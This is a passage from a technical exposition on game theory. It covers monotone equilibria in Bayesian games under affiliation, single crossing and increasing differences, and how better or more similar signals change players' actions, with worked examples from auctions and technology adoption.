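The orders in the last two sections rank distributions of types, and monotone strategies let us use them to make predictions about actions. If an outcome w is supermodular in the actions and every player's strategy σᵢ is nondecreasing, then w(σ₁(t₁), …, σₙ(tₙ)) is supermodular in the types. If the strategies stay fixed, moving the type distribution up the supermodular order therefore raises the mean of w.

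When strategies are not monotone, more dependent types can produce less dependent actions. Suppose two firms draw their types from the shared-signal example, and one acts at types 1 and 2 while the other acts only at type 0. Both act with probability 2(1 − k)/9, which falls as k rises. This can also happen when the firms use the same strategy. Suppose both act only at type 1, and an elementary transformation moves probability ε from each of (0,2) and (1,1) to (0,1) and (1,2). The types become more dependent, but the probability that both firms act falls by ε. Theorists therefore usually establish that strategies are monotone before they apply a ranking of distributions.

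To prove that a monotone equilibrium exists, one usually shows that a player has a monotone best reply whenever the opponents use monotone strategies, and then applies a fixed-point theorem. Such a best reply exists if payoffs are single-crossing and types are affiliated, or if payoffs have increasing differences and a player's beliefs rise with the player's own type.

### Single crossing with affiliated types

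Milgrom and Weber (1982) used affiliation to prove that symmetric first-price auctions have an increasing equilibrium. Athey's *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (2001) extended the idea to a large class of games. Her condition requires a player's expected payoff to have single crossing in the player's own action and type whenever all opponents use monotone strategies.

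To see why affiliation delivers this, take one opponent with a fixed monotone strategy, and let g(s) be a player's gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one when the opponent has type s. Suppose that g is at most zero below some type s* and at least zero above it. Let f(s|t) be the density of the opponent's type given the player's own type t, and take t < t′. Affiliation makes the ratio f(s|t′)/f(s|t) rise with s. If r is the ratio at s*, then

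g(s)·f(s|t′) ≥ r·g(s)·f(s|t) for every s.

Above s*, the gain is nonnegative and the ratio is at least r. Below s*, the gain is nonpositive and the ratio is at most r. Adding up over s gives

E[g | t′] ≥ r·E[g | t],

so if type t wants the higher action, so does type t′. The argument still works if a higher own type also raises the gain directly.

A strict preference at t carries over to t′ only if r is positive, which may not hold when some combinations of types are impossible. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, give an example of a first-price auction with affiliated values and possible bids of 0, 1/4 and 1/2. A bidder with value 5/16 knows the rival will bid 1/4, and strictly prefers tying at 1/4 to bidding 0. With value 7/16, the bidder knows the rival will bid 1/2, so bids of 0 and 1/4 both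 lose and the strict preference disappears. The paper proves that a monotone equilibrium still exists if the affiliated density is constant on each of finitely many rectangles.

If affiliation fails, the gain from a higher action can be single crossing in s while the expected gain is not single crossing in t. Suppose types are discrete and, for some t < t′, the ratio f(s|t′)/f(s|t) is lower at s₂ than at some s₁ < s₂. Let the gain be −α at s₁, β at s₂ and zero elsewhere, with α, β > 0. If β/α is slightly above f(s₁|t)/f(s₂|t), type t expects to gain from the higher action and type t′ expects to lose.

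The shared-signal example has this problem for every k strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a player's gain from the higher action is −2, 1 or 0 when the other player's type is 0, 1 or 2. At k = 0.4, the expected gain is −1 for type 0, 0.2 for type 1 and −0.2 for type 2. The gain doesn't depend on the other player's action, so each player has only one best reply. In the only equilibrium, type 1 takes the higher action and types 0 and 2 take the lower one. The same happens for every k between 1/4 and 1. Beliefs rise with type in all these cases, so rising beliefs are not enough to make equilibrium strategies monotone when payoffs satisfy only single crossing.

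### Adding up gains that depend on one's own type

The gain may also depend on the player's own type in a more complicated way. Expected payoffs are then sums of functions of t, and a sum can fail single crossing even when each function satisfies it. This happens in the opening section's example, where a gain that falls from 3 to 1 is added to a constant loss of 2.

In 2012, John Quah and Bruno Strulovici found the exact condition under which sums of single-crossing functions remain single crossing. If g₁ and g₂ satisfy single crossing, then every sum of the two with nonnegative weights does too if and only if, whenever one gain is positive and the other negative, the ratio of the loss (the size of the negative gain) to the positive gain does not rise with type. In that example, the ratio rises from 2/3 to 2. The condition is sufficient because, if α·g₁(t) + g₂(t) ≥ 0 with g₁(t) > 0 > g₂(t),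 then α is at least the ratio at t, and so at least the ratio at every higher type. If the ratio rises between two types, the sum violates single crossing when α lies between the two ratios. The result extends to integrals over many opponents' types if every pair of gains satisfies the condition.

When types are correlated, the functions to add up are g(s, t)·f(s|t), one for each type s of the opponent. For a lower type s that brings a loss and a higher type s′ that brings a gain, the relevant ratio is

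[−g(s, t)/g(s′, t)]·[f(s|t)/f(s′|t)].

Affiliation ensures that the second factor never rises with t, so it remains to check the first.

Consider a first-price auction in which each bidder knows their own value v. Raising a bid from b to b′ costs b′ − b against a rival who bids below b, gains v − b′ against a rival who bids between b and b′, and changes nothing against a rival who bids above b′. The ratio of loss to gain, (b′ − b)/(v − b′), falls as v rises, so the condition holds. But the bidder's payoff does not have increasing differences in their own bid and the rival's, because the benefit of raising the bid returns to zero once the rival bids above b′. Auctions therefore need affiliation or something close to it.

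### Several opponents

For games with several opponents, Athey works with log-supermodular functions, which are nonnegative functions that satisfy the affiliation inequality but need not be densities. Like affiliated densities, they keep this property when multiplied together or integrated, though only the claim about integrals needs a proof.

Let h be log-supermodular, and let H(y) be the sum of h(y, s) over the values of a single variable s. For any two values s < s′, define

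A = h(y∨z, s)·h(y∧z, s′), B = h(y∨z, s′)·h(y∧z, s),
C = h(y, s)·h(z, s′), D = h(y, s′)·h(z, s).

The product H(y∨z)·H(y∧z) contains A + B for each such pair, and H(y)·H(z) contains C + D. Log-supermodularity of h gives B ≥ C and B ≥ D directly. Applying it once at s and once at s′, and multiplying the results, gives AB ≥ CD. Therefore

B·(A + B − C − D) ≥ (B − C)·(B − D) ≥ 0.

If B is positive, A + B is at least C + D. If B is zero, C and D are zero too, so the inequality still holds. The remaining terms, with s = s′, satisfy it directly. Integrating out the opponents' types one at a time therefore leaves a log-supermodular function of the player's own action and type.

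In a first-price auction with affiliated private values, this makes the probability of winning log-supermodular in a bidder's own bid b and value v. For bids below v, the margin v − b is also log-supermodular, and so is the expected payoff, which is the product of the two. For b < b′, the ratio of the payoff from b′ to the payoff from b therefore rises with v. If b′ is at least as good as b at one value, it is also at least as good at any higher value, as single crossing requires. The same reasoning applies to price competition between firms with private costs, where profit is margin times demand, as long as higher rival prices make demand less elastic.

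### From best replies to an equilibrium

If there are finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a step function determined by the types at which it jumps. Athey shows that the lists of jump points that are best replies form a convex set, because the set of optimal actions rises with type. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium. The types need a joint density so that a player's action exactly at a jump does not affect anyone else.

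For a continuum of actions, Athey takes a sequence of equilibria on finer and finer grids. Because the strategies are bounded and nondecreasing, a subsequence converges, and its limit is an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous. In auctions, where payoffs jump when a bidder overtakes a rival, she must also show that bidders do not tie with positive probability in the limit.

David McAdams extended the result in 2003 to actions and types with several dimensions, adding the assumption of quasisupermodularity in the player's own action. In 2011 Reny, in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, required the set of best replies to be contractible (able to shrink continuously to a point) instead of convex. A nonempty set of monotone best replies always has this property, so the main task in an application is to show that monotone best replies exist.

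In 2004, Philip Reny and Shmuel Zamir proved that a first-price auction with affiliated one-dimensional signals has a monotone equilibrium even when bidders are asymmetric and each bidder's value depends on the others' signals. Single crossing can fail in this setting, but only at bids that tie for the win or that no rational bidder would make. They therefore give the bidders separate grids of possible bids, so that serious bids never tie, and take the limit as the grids become finer.

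### Increasing differences with rising beliefs

If payoffs have increasing differences, rising beliefs are enough for monotone best replies and affiliation is unnecessary, because the gain from a higher action is nondecreasing in the opponents' types when they use monotone strategies. Athey notes that rising beliefs can also replace affiliation in her theorem when payoffs have this form.

Vives and Van Zandt use these assumptions to construct the greatest and least equilibria. For the greatest, they start with every type of every player taking the highest action. At each step, every player switches to the greatest best reply to the previous step's strategies. Because these best replies rise with the opponents' strategies, the strategies never rise from one step to the next and never fall below any equilibrium. They also remain monotone in type. With continuous payoffs, their limit is an equilibrium,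 and therefore the greatest one. Starting from the lowest actions gives the least equilibrium in the same way.

The table applies this procedure to the adoption game from the opening section, where a firm of type s earns s − 7/4 from adopting, plus 1 if the other firm adopts. It lists the expected gain from adopting for types 0, 1 and 2.

| The other firm adopts at types | k = 0.1 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
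| 0, 1 and 2 | −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 | −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.15, −0.05, 0.95 | −1.35, 0.05, 1.05 |
| 2 | −1.45, −0.45, 0.65 | −1.55, −0.55, 0.85 |
| None | −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 | −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 |

Starting from the top, types 1 and 2 adopt after one step. At k = 0.4 they continue to adopt, so this is the greatest equilibrium. At k = 0.1, type 1 drops out at the next step, and the procedure stops with only type 2 adopting. Starting from the bottom, only type 2 adopts at either value of k. At k = 0.1 both procedures end at the same strategies, so the equilibrium is unique.

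In the shared-signal example, payoffs have increasing differences and beliefs rise at every k, so the method applies throughout, although affiliation fails. Athey's existence theorem would not apply directly even with affiliation, because the types are discrete. The theorem of Vives and Van Zandt covers both discrete and continuous types.

### When beliefs shift upwards

The greatest and least equilibria rise if every type's beliefs about the others shift upwards by first-order stochastic dominance. Each type then gains at least as much as before from a higher action against given monotone strategies, so each step of the construction gives strategies that are at least as high. Other equilibria may not rise.

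This result does not directly cover a change in dependence that holds the marginals fixed. For two players with a common prior,

Σₜ P(t)·P(other's type ≥ s | t) = P(other's type ≥ s),

and the right-hand side does not change. Beliefs can't shift upwards for some types without shifting downwards for others. The same is true of more players, because the beliefs of a player's types average to the joint distribution of the others' types, and no distribution dominates a different one with the same marginals. The result does cover changes that make players more optimistic, including when players have different priors, which Vives and Van Zandt allow.

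To predict the effect of greater dependence, a theorist must also know which types might change their decisions. In the adoption game, if types 1 and 2 adopt, raising k from 0.1 to 0.4 makes type 0 less confident that the other firm will adopt. This has no effect because type 0 never adopts. Type 1 becomes more confident, and the greatest equilibrium rises.

A model in Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, shows how monotone strategies simplify an equilibrium problem. A continuum of players decide whether to adopt a technology, which gives a benefit β times the share of players who adopt. Their private costs are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ. Treating a lower cost as a higher type, the game satisfies the conditions above, so its extremal equilibria have the form "adopt if the cost is at most c". A player whose cost is exactly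 c must be indifferent, which gives

c = β·Φ(√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))·(c − m)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The right-hand side has a slope of at most β·√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))/(σ√(2π)), so the equilibrium is unique if this is below 1. With β = 1, m = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the bound is 1.33 at ρ = 0, and there are three solutions. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.77, and only c = 0.5 remains. A higher correlation makes the marginal player's estimate of how many others will adopt less sensitive to the cut-off. At ρ = 1 the players know one another's costs, and several equilibria reappear.

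### Choosing between the two methods

| | Single crossing and affiliation | Increasing differences and rising beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical games | First-price auctions, price competition with log-supermodular profits | Technology adoption, bank runs, currency attacks |
| Conclusion | Some equilibrium is monotone | The greatest and least equilibria are monotone |
| Effect of upward shifts in beliefs | Not determined by the existence theorem | Both extremal equilibria rise |
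| Shared-signal example | Fails for 0 < k < 1 | Works for every k |

It makes sense to check first whether payoffs have increasing differences, because the conditions on beliefs are then weaker and the conclusion is stronger. Vives and Vravosinos note that if a theorist needs only a pure-strategy equilibrium, not necessarily a monotone one, complementary actions are enough without any condition on beliefs.

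Affiliation without suitable payoffs does not even guarantee a pure equilibrium. Athey discusses an example of Radner and Rosenthal in which two players' types are uniform on the triangle 0 ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ 1 and therefore affiliated. Each player chooses one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if their actions match. Player 1 wants to imitate any rule that player 2 follows, while player 2 wants to do the opposite of any rule that player 1 follows, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

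The methods extend to games with several periods only under stronger conditions. Vives and Vravosinos cite Mensch (2020), who shows that supermodular payoffs and independent types are not enough to make best replies monotone in games with at least three periods.

### First-price auctions without affiliation

De Castro shows that Milgrom and Weber's existence proof for symmetric first-price auctions works under a weaker assumption than affiliation. With two bidders and private values, it is enough that F(y|x)/f(y|x) does not rise with x, the condition introduced earlier, which lies between affiliation and rising beliefs. The proof even works if, for each y, this ratio is no larger at values of x above y than at x = y, and no smaller at values below y.

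Rising beliefs alone are not enough, and a continuous version of the shared-signal example demonstrates this. Let each bidder's value be a type from the example plus an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Values then lie between 0 and 3, and beliefs rise with a bidder's own value. In a symmetric increasing equilibrium, the bid function b must satisfy

b′(t) = (t − b(t))·f(t|t)/F(t|t).

De Castro proves that this equation leaves only one candidate when the density is positive and constant on each square of a grid, as it is here. At k = 0.4, the candidate is b(t) = t/2 up to t = 1 and then rises to 0.95 at t = 1.5 and 1.25 at t = 2.

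Now consider a bidder whose value is just above 2. This bidder thinks the rival's value is below 2 with probability 0.4 and below 1.5 with probability 0.3. Bidding 1.25 earns 0.75·0.4 = 0.30, and bidding 0.95 earns 1.05·0.3 = 0.315. The candidate is therefore not an equilibrium.

The problem occurs at every k strictly between 0 and 1. A bidder with a value just below 2 thinks that the rival probably has a value between 1 and 2, and so faces strong competition from bids slightly below b(2). A bidder with a value just above 2 thinks those values are less likely, relative to all values below 2. Lowering the bid a little would lose this bidder fewer auctions than it would lose the first bidder, so the candidate bid is too high.

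De Castro's own counterexample does not work, although his conclusion is correct. It uses a density on the unit square proportional to 1/(1 + 4(x − y)²), for which f(t|t)/F(t|t) is 2/arctan(2t). He instead uses 1/(2·arctan(2t)), a quarter of the correct value, so his bids are too low. He concludes that a bidder with value 0.5 would gain by bidding like one with value 1. With the correct ratio, a bidder with value 1 bids about 0.60, which is more than 0.5, so the deviation would lose money. The density also satisfies his weaker sufficient condition, so the auction has a monotone equilibrium.

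Positive dependence is not necessary either. In de Castro's grid simulations, 43% of the densities with three cells per side have a symmetric increasing equilibrium, and most of those lack rising beliefs. With nine cells per side, the share with such an equilibrium falls to 0.6%, though these are the same rough densities as before. Auctions without a symmetric increasing equilibrium may still have other equilibria, including mixed ones.

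Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a two-bidder auction with no monotone equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, but its values are negatively related. The pair of values is (0,1), (1/2,1/2) or (1,0) with equal probability, and bids are multiples of 1/10. Bidders never bid more than their values, and each wins half the time in a tie. A bidder with value 1 knows that the rival has value 0 and bids 0, so the best bid is 1/10. In a monotone equilibrium, a bidder with value 1/2 therefore bids at most 1/10. But a bidder with value 1/2 always faces a rival with the same value. Each would rather bid 1/10 than 0, and if both bid 1/10, each would rather bid 2/10.

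The auction has a non-monotone equilibrium in which bidders with value 1/2 bid 4/10 and those with value 1 bid 1/10. Because a bidder with a higher value expects a weaker rival here, this example is not evidence that monotone equilibrium fails under positive dependence.

When values are discrete, a pure equilibrium may not exist even if the values are independent. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that with affiliated private values there is always a monotone equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which every bid a bidder might make with a higher value is at least as high as every bid they might make with a lower one.

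### Monotone equilibria with dominated actions

A monotone equilibrium may still be implausible. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) describes an auction in which one bidder's value lies between 0 and 5, the other's between 7 and 8, and bids are whole numbers. In one equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Both strategies are constant and therefore monotone. But for the first bidder, bidding 5 is never better than bidding 0, and it is worse if the second bidder bids less than 5.

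He and colleagues call an equilibrium admissible if almost no type uses such a weakly dominated action. They call it perfect if each type's action remains optimal when opponents make small mistakes that put some probability on every action. With finitely many actions, every perfect monotone equilibrium is admissible.

Athey's and McAdams's conditions do not guarantee that either kind exists. In one counterexample by He and colleagues, each action consists of two choices between 0 and 1, and player 1's only undominated actions are (0,1) and (1,0). Neither is higher than the other, so a monotone strategy that uses only these actions must be constant. If player 1 always chooses (0,1), player 2's best reply leads player 1 to switch to (1,0), and player 2's best reply to (1,0) leads player 1 back to (0,1). The game has a monotone equilibrium, but none that is admissible.

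A second example has two actions per player and independent types, uniform between 0 and 1. If player 2 takes the higher action at types above x, player 1's expected gain from the higher action is

(7/4 − 2x)·(1 + x/6 − 2t/3)

for type t. The second factor is always positive, so the gain has the same sign for every type, and single crossing holds. The only monotone equilibrium has x = 7/8, where every type of player 1 is indifferent, and player 1 takes the higher action at types above 4/5. Small mistakes by player 2 break this indifference. Any mistakes that leave type 4/5 indifferent make the gain fall with type, so lower types would want the higher action and higher types the lower one. The equilibrium is therefore not perfect.

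He and colleagues prove that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists if each player's expected payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in own action and type whenever the opponents use monotone strategies. Games with supermodular payoffs and affiliated types satisfy these conditions. Rising beliefs also give the required increasing differences, by the argument given earlier.

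Even in such games, the greatest equilibrium may not be perfect. Suppose action 1 pays 0 if the other player also takes it and −1 otherwise, while action 0 always pays 0. Both players taking action 1 is the greatest equilibrium, but action 1 is weakly dominated, so only the equilibrium in which both take action 0 is perfect.

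## Predicting the effect of a better signal for one player

Suppose one firm gets a more accurate forecast of demand while its rivals' forecasts stay the same. This changes the dependence between that firm's signal and the state. Basak and colleagues distinguish such new information from a change that only makes players' information more similar.

### Comparing signals by rank

The prior fixes the marginal distribution of the state, but two forecasts may have different marginals, for instance because they use different scales. If the signals are continuous, we can remove this difference by replacing each signal s with its rank z = F(s), the probability of a signal no higher than s. The rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every continuous signal, and it gives the player the same information as s. Signals affect payoffs only through the actions that players choose, so the relabelling leaves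 the game unchanged. If a signal has finitely many values, we can make its rank uniform by adding randomness that gives the player no information. For example, if the signal is low with probability 1/3 and high otherwise, we draw z uniformly between 0 and 1/3 when it is low and between 1/3 and 1 when it is high.

One signal then ranks above another in the supermodular order if P(z ≤ t, ω ≤ w) is at least as large under the first for every t and w, where ω is the state. Dividing by t shows that realizations in the bottom fraction t of the higher-ranked signal are, on average, at least as strong evidence of a low state, and those in the top fraction are at least as strong evidence of a high state.

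Many signals remain unranked. Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, signal A reveals whether it is at least 1, and signal B reveals whether it is 2. The probability that z ≤ 1/3 and ω = 0 is 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, but the probability that z ≤ 2/3 and ω ≤ 1 is 1/2 for A and 2/3 for B. Neither signal therefore ranks above the other, and which is better depends on the decision.

### Why the supermodular order measures quality

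If a single decision maker's payoff u(a, ω) has increasing differences and their beliefs about the state rise with the signal z, their best action σ(z) is nondecreasing. The payoff u(σ(z), ω) is then supermodular in the signal and the state. A higher-ranked signal raises the mean of this function even if the decision maker keeps the same rule σ, and adjusting the rule can only raise it further.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, prove that the order is also necessary. If a new signal z′ does not rank above the old signal z, then for some t and w

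P(z′ > t, ω > w) < P(z > t, ω > w).

Suppose a decision maker can do nothing, which yields 0, or take an action that yields 1 − K if ω > w and −K otherwise, where K is the probability that ω > w given z′ = t. With the new signal, the decision maker acts when z′ > t and gets an expected payoff of P(z′ > t, ω > w) − K(1 − t). With the old signal, acting when z > t gives a higher expected payoff, so this decision maker prefers the old signal.

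The same method gives different orders for different payoffs. If the gain from a higher action is concave in the state, as for a risk-averse investor choosing between a safe and a risky project, the better signal is the one whose high values indicate less risk.

### A worked example

Let the state and the signal be the two variables of the shared-signal example, so both are uniform on {0, 1, 2} and a higher k means a better signal. The player chooses a number a and earns −(a − ω)².

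After signal s, the player's best choice is the expected state, 1 + k(s − 1), so the player chooses 1 − k, 1 or 1 + k. The state has variance 2/3, and these choices have variance k²·2/3. The expected loss that remains is the difference between the two variances, so the signal reduces the expected loss by k²·2/3.

The value of information grows with the square of k because the player relies more on a better signal. Under a fixed rule a = 1 + m(s − 1), the gain over ignoring the signal is (2/3)(2mk − m²), which is linear in k. The best rule sets m = k, so the value of information is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex in k.

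If quality costs c·k, the net gain 2k²/3 − ck is also convex, so it is largest at k = 0 or k = 1. The player buys k = 1 if c is below 2/3 and k = 0 if c is above 2/3. The table shows the case c = 0.4.

| k | Value of the signal | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

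A small purchase is worse than none, although a full purchase is worth making.

Two decision makers may also value the same improvement differently. Athey and Levin show that, under standard conditions on costs and demand, a monopolist buys less information about its production costs than a social planner would. Suppose the demand price is 1 − q for quantity q and the firm has constant marginal cost. If the expected marginal cost is m, the monopolist produces (1 − m)/2 and earns (1 − m)²/4, while the planner produces 1 − m and generates a surplus of (1 − m)²/2. The planner's output responds twice as much to information about costs, and that information is worth twice as much to the planner.

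### Better signals in games

Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, extend the argument to several players with a common unknown state, such as firms that set prices under uncertain demand. Each player first spends αᵢ on signal quality. Nobody else observes this choice, so the purchase is covert. Each player then sees a signal and chooses an action. Their assumptions are as follows:

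- A player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has strictly increasing differences between that action and both the others' actions and the state.
- The signals are independent given the state, and each rises with the state by first-order stochastic dominance.
- A player's beliefs about the state and the others' signals rise with the player's own signal.
- Higher spending moves the joint distribution of the player's signal and the state up the supermodular order.

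For given qualities, the game has a greatest equilibrium in monotone strategies, by the theorem of Vives and Van Zandt. Starting from this equilibrium, Amir and Lazzati show that a player who secretly buys a better signal gets a higher payoff before subtracting its cost. The proof reduces the game to a decision problem. Averaging player i's payoff over the others' signals in each state gives

v(a, ω) = E[u(a, σ₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ), ω) | ω],

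where σ₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ) are the others' actions. A higher state raises the gain from a higher action directly, and it also raises the others' signals and hence their actions, so v has increasing differences. Because the purchase is covert, the others' strategies do not change. The player therefore faces a single-person problem with payoff v, and the earlier argument applies. Conditional independence is essential, since otherwise the player's signal could reveal something about the others' signals beyond what it reveals about the state.

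Averaging over the others' signals preserves increasing differences but not necessarily single crossing, so Amir and Lazzati rule out the order Lehmann designed for single-crossing payoffs.

### More extreme actions

In Amir and Lazzati's model, a better signal also leads a player to take lower actions after sufficiently low signals and higher actions after sufficiently high ones, if the other players' strategies are fixed. With finitely many signals, this always holds for the lowest and highest signals. The order requires the joint probability of the lowest signal and a state of at most w to rise for every w, so the lowest signal becomes worse news about the state.

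After an intermediate signal, better information can raise or lower the player's action. After signal 1 in the worked example, a higher k makes both extreme states less likely, and under squared error the two changes cancel, leaving the action unchanged. A player who gains from a higher action only in state 2 would lower the action, because state 2 becomes less likely. Amir and Lazzati note that the result may be empty with a continuum of signals, because beliefs could fluctuate rapidly near the ends of the range. This problem does not arise for normal signals, and the strategy rotates around the mean signal.

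### When players buy the best signal or the worst

Amir and Lazzati's main result assumes that quality has increasing returns, meaning that the joint distribution function F(s, ω; α) is convex in spending α at every point (s, ω). Under any fixed monotone strategy, the player's payoff is the mean of a supermodular function and is therefore convex in α. The best payoff is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is also convex, and it remains convex after subtracting the cost. The player therefore buys either the lowest or the highest quality available, apart from ties.

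The information stage then reduces to a game with two choices per player. If the highest quality reveals the state and each player gains enough from having it when the others do too, then all players choosing it is an equilibrium, and they play the game with complete information. But the reduced game may have several equilibria, or none in pure strategies. Amir and Lazzati note that with two players it either has complementary choices under some labelling or resembles matching pennies.

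In the online appendix to the paper, Amir and Lazzati (2015) solve an example with two players, in which player i earns, up to a constant,

−(1 − γ)(aᵢ − ω)² − γ(aᵢ − ā)²,

where ā is the average action and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much players care about matching it. State and signals are normal, and a correlation of α between signal and state costs α. Both players buying perfect signals is an equilibrium if

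(1 − 3γ/4)·σ² ≥ 1,

where σ² is the variance of the state. Neither buying any information is an equilibrium if

(1 − γ)²·σ²/(1 − 3γ/4) ≤ 1.

At γ = 0.5, the first condition requires a variance of at least 1.6 and the second a variance of at most 2.5, so both equilibria exist when the variance is between these values. A player gains more from learning the state when the other player's action also follows it.

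### How restrictive the convexity condition is

Amir and Lazzati describe their convexity condition as restrictive. It requires that returns to spending never diminish, which can hold only over a limited range of budgets because no signal is better than a perfect one. It also requires that the same combinations of signal and state have positive probability at every quality level. The condition holds when a player receives a better signal with probability k(α) and a worse one otherwise, provided k is convex. The worked example satisfies it because quality is proportional to spending.

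The prediction can fail when returns diminish fast enough. If quality k in the worked example costs k⁴, the player maximises 2k²/3 − k⁴ and buys k ≈ 0.58. Mildly diminishing returns are not enough. If quality costs c·k^(3/2), the value of the signal is proportional to spending to the power 4/3, which is still convex, so the player again chooses either the lowest or the highest quality.

The appendix's example does not satisfy the condition. The derivative of a normal joint distribution function with respect to the correlation is the joint density. At a point where the signal is one standard deviation above its mean and the state is one below, this density falls as the correlation rises, so the distribution function is not convex in the correlation. The extreme choices come from the quadratic payoffs, which make the payoff under any fixed linear strategy linear in the correlation.

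The opposite assumption of diminishing returns does not give a corresponding theorem, because the maximum of concave functions need not be concave. The appendix gives a sufficient condition for the value of information to be concave, but this condition requires the expected payoff to be jointly concave in the action and the signal's quality, which does not follow from simple separate conditions on payoffs and signals.

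### Lehmann's order

Lehmann (1988) argues in *Comparing Location Experiments* that calling a signal better only if it is better for every decision problem is too demanding. This is David Blackwell's standard, and he showed that it holds exactly when one can produce the worse signal by adding noise that is independent of the state to the better one. The worked example meets this standard, since replacing some signals with fresh draws lowers k.

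Lehmann instead considers signals with the monotone likelihood ratio property and decision problems in which higher signals call for higher actions. Let F(x|ω) and G(y|ω) be the distribution functions of the old and new signals in state ω. The new signal is better if

G⁻¹(F(x|ω)|ω) rises with ω for every x.

This expression converts an old signal into the new signal at the same percentile within the state. The condition is the Yanagimoto–Okamoto order in Fang and Joe's form, with the state as the first variable and the signal as the second. If the old signal is x = ω + σε, where ω is the state and ε is noise, reducing σ to σ′ makes the expression (1 − σ′/σ)ω + (σ′/σ)x, which rises with ω. Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, gives an equivalent description closer to Blackwell's, in which the worse signal is the better one plus noise that tends to be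 higher in lower states.

Lehmann's order guarantees a higher payoff under single crossing, but the supermodular order does not. Athey and Levin show this with two signals about a state that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The entries are joint probabilities in 24ths.

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal is low | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| First signal is high | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Second signal is low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
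| Second signal is high | 2 | 4 | 6 |

One elementary transformation turns the first signal into the second, so the second ranks higher in the supermodular order. If an action pays −2, 1.5 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2, and doing nothing pays 0, the gain from acting crosses zero once but falls from state 1 to state 2. The player acts only when the signal is high, and earns 8.5/24 on average with the first signal but only 8/24 with the second.

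The supermodular ranking also depends on the prior. If state 2 were impossible, the first signal would be better, because it separates states 0 and 1 more sharply. Athey and Levin prove that, for signals with the likelihood ratio property, the ranking becomes Lehmann's order if the better signal must give a higher payoff at every prior for all payoffs with increasing differences. Changing the prior reweights the gain in each state, which can turn a nondecreasing gain into one that is only single crossing. In a game with a known common prior, the supermodular order can therefore rank more pairs of signals than Lehmann's order.

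### How better information spreads actions

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, study how a better signal for one player changes the whole distribution of equilibrium actions. They also use the supermodular order, for games where actions are complements and each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action. A better signal spreads beliefs out, and its effect on the mean action depends on whether the best action is a convex or concave function of beliefs.

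A firm chooses output a without knowing the price, which is distributed like the state in the worked example. When k = 0.5, the firm expects a price of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 and sets marginal cost equal to that expected price. With no information, it always produces 1.

| Marginal cost | Output after signals 0, 1 and 2 | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| √a | 0.25, 1, 2.25 | 1.17 |
| a | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 |
| a² | 0.71, 1, 1.22 | 0.98 |

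Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno prove that actions become more dispersed with a higher mean if each player's marginal payoff is convex in every action and the complementarities grow stronger as actions rise. An example is a joint project that succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the members' efforts. If marginal payoffs are concave and the complementarities weaken as actions rise, actions become more dispersed with a lower mean. Quadratic payoffs satisfy both sets of conditions, so the mean stays the same. The supermodular order is also necessary for these conclusions. If one signal does not rank above another in this order, there is a game with quadratic payoffs in which the first signal does not make actions more dispersed than the second does.

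Monotone strategies alone do not guarantee that a better signal makes a player's actions more variable. Suppose the state is high or low, and a player takes actions 0, 0.1, 1, 1.9 and 2 when they believe the probability of a high state is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A signal that leads to beliefs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with equal probability gives actions a variance of 0.67. A noisier version of the signal leads to beliefs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and gives a variance of 0.87. The variance is higher because the noise replaces the belief 0.3 with 0.2 and 0.4, where the actions are close to the extremes of 0 and 2.

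### When other players know about the better signal

In Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's comparison, everyone knows how good each player's signal is, so improving one player's signal changes the others' behaviour too. In the two-player example with γ = 0.5, suppose player 1 knows the state. Player 1's action moves by 0.8 for each unit change in the state if player 2 has no information, and by 1 if player 2 also knows the state.

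Amir and Lazzati's results cover only covert purchases. They note that their method does not appear to extend to games where players observe one another's signal quality, and call a general treatment an important open question. A visible purchase can hurt the buyer. In the same example, suppose player 2 has a noisy signal and that m(a₂ − μ)² is subtracted from player 1's payoff, where μ is the mean of the state. This does not change incentives for a given information structure, because player 1 does not control a₂. But if player 2 learns that player 1 has bought a better signal, player 2 responds more strongly to their own signal, and for large enough m the extra penalty exceeds the value of the information to player 1. A covert purchase avoids this penalty because it does not change player 2's strategy.

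In an earlier draft, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2020) call the difference between the two cases the value of transparency. For an incumbent facing an entrant, the sign of this value depends on how the entrant responds to the incumbent's information and on whether that response helps or harms the incumbent.

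## Predicting the effect of more similar information across players

In games with normal types and linear best replies, a theorist needs only the correlation between types to predict the effect of more similar information. Suppose two players' types are standard normal with correlation ρ, and each player's best action is

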